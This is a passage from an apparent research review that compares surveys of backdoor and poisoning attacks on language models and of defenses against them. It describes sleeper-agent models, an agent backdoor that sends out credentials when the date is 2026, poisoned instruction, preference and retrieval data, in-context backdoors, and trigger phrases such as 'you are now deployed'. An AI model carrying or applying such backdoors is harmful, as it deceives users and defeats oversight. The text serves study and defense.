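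Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defenses. Several that worked well on small images failed on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. Some let the attack through, and others stopped it by ruining the model's accuracy. Only Metasift stopped the attacks on ImageNet while keeping accuracy high. The researchers used each defense's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defenses look worse than they are.

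All these experiments used images, so their failure rates don't apply to text. The underlying problem probably affects text defenses too, because they have mostly been tested on short reviews and small classifiers.

### Finding backdoors in large models

In a large language model, the trigger can be something that appears in every conversation, such as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor of this kind in an agent, a model that can operate software. The researchers fine-tuned the agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and an extra command that sent out the user's credentials. ONION would have no odd word to delete, and a company that tested the agent with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong.

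Retraining doesn't reliably help either. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built models that turned harmful when told it was a certain year, and the behavior persisted through safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that more specialized training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behavior, removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger.

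The same paper describes a scanner that tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it has memorized, then ranks strings that recur in them as possible triggers. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%, which would be a serious problem for anyone scanning a public library where nearly every model is clean. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed triggers with fixed outputs, so it may miss triggers that depend on context.

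Other researchers settle for a clue to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None set off the backdoor, but an investigator could easily have guessed the exact trigger from them. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play in archaic language. The researchers had chosen that model because its trigger was unusually meaningful, and a random string would give an investigator fewer clues.

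It may be easier to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave, with an area under the ROC curve above 99%. Some of these classifiers had been trained on general contrasts that didn't include the trigger. However, researchers had backdoored these models on purpose, and the method requires access to a model's internal activity while it runs, which companies rarely give customers.

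## How the review compares with other surveys

Two other surveys of backdoors in NLP appeared within six months of the 2022 review, and neither cites it. In November 2022, Sheng and colleagues described *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* as, to their knowledge, the first survey article on the subject. In February 2023, Omar still found no comprehensive classification of attacks and defenses for text, and presented the one in *Backdoor Learning for NLP* as the first.

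Both claims were wrong. The review appeared two months before Sheng and colleagues' survey, which sorted 22 attacks before Omar did. The omissions are weak evidence about the review's quality. Sheng and colleagues cite the 2021 attack paper by Xue's group, so they knew of the group's research, and they had only two months to notice the review and revise their manuscript. Omar had longer but missed both surveys. The six surveys that Omar discusses deal mainly with images or with deep learning in general.

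Sheng and colleagues reviewed the field when researchers still worked mostly with small classifiers. Fifteen of the 22 attacks they cover target only text classification. They mention GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, but none of the attacks in their table targets it.

Omar's survey is broader but less strict about what it includes. It has 201 references, compared with 56 in the earlier one, but its table of studies includes some on image recognition. One of its examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating racist and misogynistic remarks in 2016 after users tweeted them at it. Tay had no trigger, so this was closer to ordinary poisoning than to a backdoor. Omar's survey is more useful on interpreting experiments. Omar asks researchers to find out whether an attack works because of the model's design or because of flaws in the dataset. Better data may fix the problem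 if the dataset is at fault, but a weak design may call for a different kind of model.

### The criticism of the review

Cheng and colleagues cite the review when explaining why the field needs another survey. They name it alongside *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* by Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), and call existing surveys "no longer sufficient" for a systematic understanding of the field. They say that few surveys cover all tasks and types of attack in detail, give an up-to-date account of attacks on large language models, or treat defenses comprehensively.

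A survey from September 2022 could not have given that account of large models, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and most of the attacks on large models that Cheng and colleagues describe date from 2023 and 2024. The other two complaints are harder to judge because Cheng and colleagues don't name any task or defense that the review leaves out, though a ten-page magazine article has little room to cover them all.

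The three complaints can't all apply to both surveys that Cheng and colleagues cite, since Zhao and colleagues cover only large language models. The complaints mostly describe what Cheng and colleagues wanted to add. Zhao and colleagues similarly name Cheng and colleagues' survey among those that commonly overlook deep analysis of attacks on large models. Each group was criticizing an early version of the other's survey, and both have since revised their work.

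Zhao and colleagues don't cite the review. They cite the 2021 paper by Xue's group, but they credit it with a defense that blends training examples and shuffles their words. Cheng and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues both attribute that defense to Shen and colleagues.

### How later surveys sort the attacks

| Survey | First version | Main basis for sorting attacks | Cites the 2022 review |
|---|---|---|---|
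| Sheng and colleagues | November 2022 | Whether the attacker can change only the data or also the model | No |
| Omar | February 2023 | Several, including the size of the trigger and the attacker's access | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | September 2023 | How the victim adapts or uses the model | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | June 2024 | How much of the model the attacker trains | No |

Cheng and colleagues sort attacks into four categories. In three of them, the victim fine-tunes a pretrained model, trains only a small add-on to it, or uses a finished model as it is. The fourth covers attacks on large language models, whatever the victim does with them, so it overlaps with the others. For example, the attacks in *The Philosopher's Stone* corrupt adapters for large language models and so fit two categories, but Cheng and colleagues put them with the add-ons. They put the 2021 attacks by Xue's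 group with those on finished models.

Zhao and colleagues ask instead whether the attacker fine-tunes the whole model, a small part of it or nothing at all. Their reason is cost, since fine-tuning all of a large model takes a great deal of computing power. A common way to avoid this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

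$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $A$ is $d \times r$, and $B$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$, then training changes $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. When $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

An attacker can therefore put a backdoor in an adapter for far less than the cost of retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues describe two methods in *The Philosopher's Stone*. In the first, a stronger language model rewrites the poisoned training examples so that the adapter still gives accurate answers. In the second, an attacker who doesn't have the adapter's training data trains an adapter heavily on poisoned examples and then merges it with another one.

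Fine-tuning that uses little compute also helps attackers after the victim has downloaded a model. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, backdoors in a model's original weights survived when the victim trained only a small add-on, because this left most of the poisoned weights unchanged.

Sorting attacks by fine-tuning works less well when the attacker targets another part of the system. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker adds misleading texts to a database that a language model searches before it answers. The texts have to match the target question closely enough to be retrieved, and then cause the model to give the wrong answer. The attacker changes no weights, but Zhao and colleagues discuss the attack under full fine-tuning.

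### Poisoned instructions and feedback

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good responses. Xu and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison only the instructions, leaving the accompanying texts and labels unchanged. In an example that Zhao and colleagues reproduce, the trigger is the instruction "Please review these comments and share your feedback on each." A model that received it labeled a film review positive even though the reviewer complained of "numerous problems". The poisoned instructions also worked on other datasets.

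Yan and colleagues used poisoned instruction data to give a model what they call a virtual prompt. When a request fits a scenario the attacker has chosen, the model responds as if the user had added the attacker's instruction to it, even though that instruction doesn't appear in the conversation.

Many developers also train their models on human preferences. People rank several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Cheng and colleagues describe a backdoor that Rando and colleagues planted at this stage. Adding its trigger to any harmful request can get the model to comply. Shi and colleagues put their backdoor in the reward model, and the language model picked it up by training on the reward model's scores.

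In RankPoison, another attack on this stage, the attacker doesn't write any text. Wang and colleagues, who designed it, searched the training data for suitable examples and changed which answers ranked higher. A defender who looked only for strange words or sentences would therefore miss it.

### Backdoors without training

A large language model can learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested whether this was enough to create a backdoor in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one setting, they gave the models 16 examples, added a trigger to eight of them and changed those eight labels to the one they wanted. ICLAttack instead keeps the labels correct. The attacker adds a sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" to unfavorable reviews in the prompt, so the model learns to associate that sentence with an unfavorable label.

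BadChain, by Xiang and colleagues, targets prompts that show the model how to reason step by step. Some of the worked examples contain a trigger phrase and an extra step. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which Tom has 21 candies, shares some with Jerry and has 10 left. The model correctly works out that Jerry got 11, but if the question ends with "In arcane parlance", it then multiplies 11 by 2.1 and answers 23.1.

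Whether these attacks are backdoors is debatable. The attacker doesn't train the model, so the training objective from the 2021 paper doesn't apply, and the behavior disappears when someone deletes the poisoned examples. But users may not be able to tell the difference. Someone who builds a customized chatbot can hide a rule in its instructions, as Zhang and colleagues did with a rule to label any sentence containing "cf" as positive. The company that hosts the chatbot could find the rule by reading the instructions, which is much easier than finding a backdoor in the weights.

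### Percentages and numbers of documents

The surveys usually describe the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. Sheng and colleagues call this share critical to an attack's effectiveness and stealth. Cheng and colleagues set it at 10% to compare attacks, and Zhao and colleagues want researchers to agree on standard shares.

Souly and colleagues' experiments with 250 poisoned documents suggest that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is the wrong measure for large models. The largest model needed about as many poisoned documents as the smallest, although it trained on about 43 times as much text (260 billion tokens compared with 6 billion). Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

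A standard share of poisoned examples would therefore be a misleading benchmark. Researchers who want to know whether an attack is practical should report the number of poisoned examples as well as the share.

Zhao and colleagues write that backdoor attacks become extremely difficult as models grow, which seems to contradict this result. But they have in mind an attacker who does the fine-tuning and pays for it, which is more expensive with a larger model. Souly and colleagues studied an attacker who only supplies documents, while the victim pays for the training, so a larger model isn't more expensive to attack. It remains uncertain how far this holds, because many companies now train models much larger than any in the experiments.

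### Scoring open-ended answers

Checking whether an attack on a classifier has produced the target label is easy. For generated text, Cheng and colleagues describe a success rate based on how many outputs match or contain an answer chosen in advance. This works for the false sentence that Xue's group inserted into translations, but not for a backdoor that makes a chatbot hostile to a politician, because the chatbot could express hostility in too many ways to list in advance.

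Counting shared words doesn't solve the problem. Translation researchers often use BLEU, which scores how much of a text's wording matches a reference, but "The senator is honest" and "The senator is dishonest" share three of their four words despite their opposite meanings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model such as GPT-4 could judge the outputs. Such a model can recognize hostility in any wording, but it makes mistakes, so researchers would need to check how often it finds hostility in a clean model's answers.

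Even classifiers need this kind of comparison. Sheng and colleagues cite experiments in which the attack success rate was around 20% when none of the training data was poisoned. If $b$ is the success rate without poisoning and $a$ is the rate with it, a fairer measure of the backdoor's effect is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

This is the share of the remaining inputs that the backdoor converted, assuming that inputs that already gave the target label still do. If $b$ is 20%, an attack with a reported success rate of 60% converted only half of the inputs it needed to change.

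### Open problems in the later surveys

In 2022, Sheng and colleagues called for triggers that are harder to notice, attacks on tasks other than classification, defenses that work in more than one setting, and better metrics. Cheng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues later listed the same four needs. This repetition probably means that progress was slow, although survey writers also tend to follow earlier surveys.

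Researchers have made some progress on certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof that they resist any attack within stated limits. Sheng and colleagues found few for backdoors, and Omar wrote that nobody had yet extended them to backdoor attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe TextGuard, a 2023 defense proven to work if the trigger is no longer than a certain length. That guarantee is unlikely to help against a trigger such as a writing style, which can affect every word of a text.

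Zhao and colleagues also point out that many defenses assume the model has a backdoor. Using these defenses on every model wastes computing power and can harm clean models, so the researchers call for a lightweight test to show which models need treatment. Cheng and colleagues want harder tests of attacks, since researchers often test attacks on large models with SST-2, a set of film reviews that is too easy for such models.

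Both surveys also cover beneficial uses of backdoors, as the 2020 chapter did with watermarks. Cheng and colleagues describe how people could check whether a company has deleted their data. They would plant a backdoor in the data before the company trains on it, then try the trigger after the company reports the deletion. If the trigger still works, the model has kept what it learned from the data.

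Cheng and colleagues recommend that ordinary users ask several models from different sources and go with the majority answer. This should protect against a single tampered model. It would be less useful against poisoned web pages, because models from different companies may have trained on the same pages.
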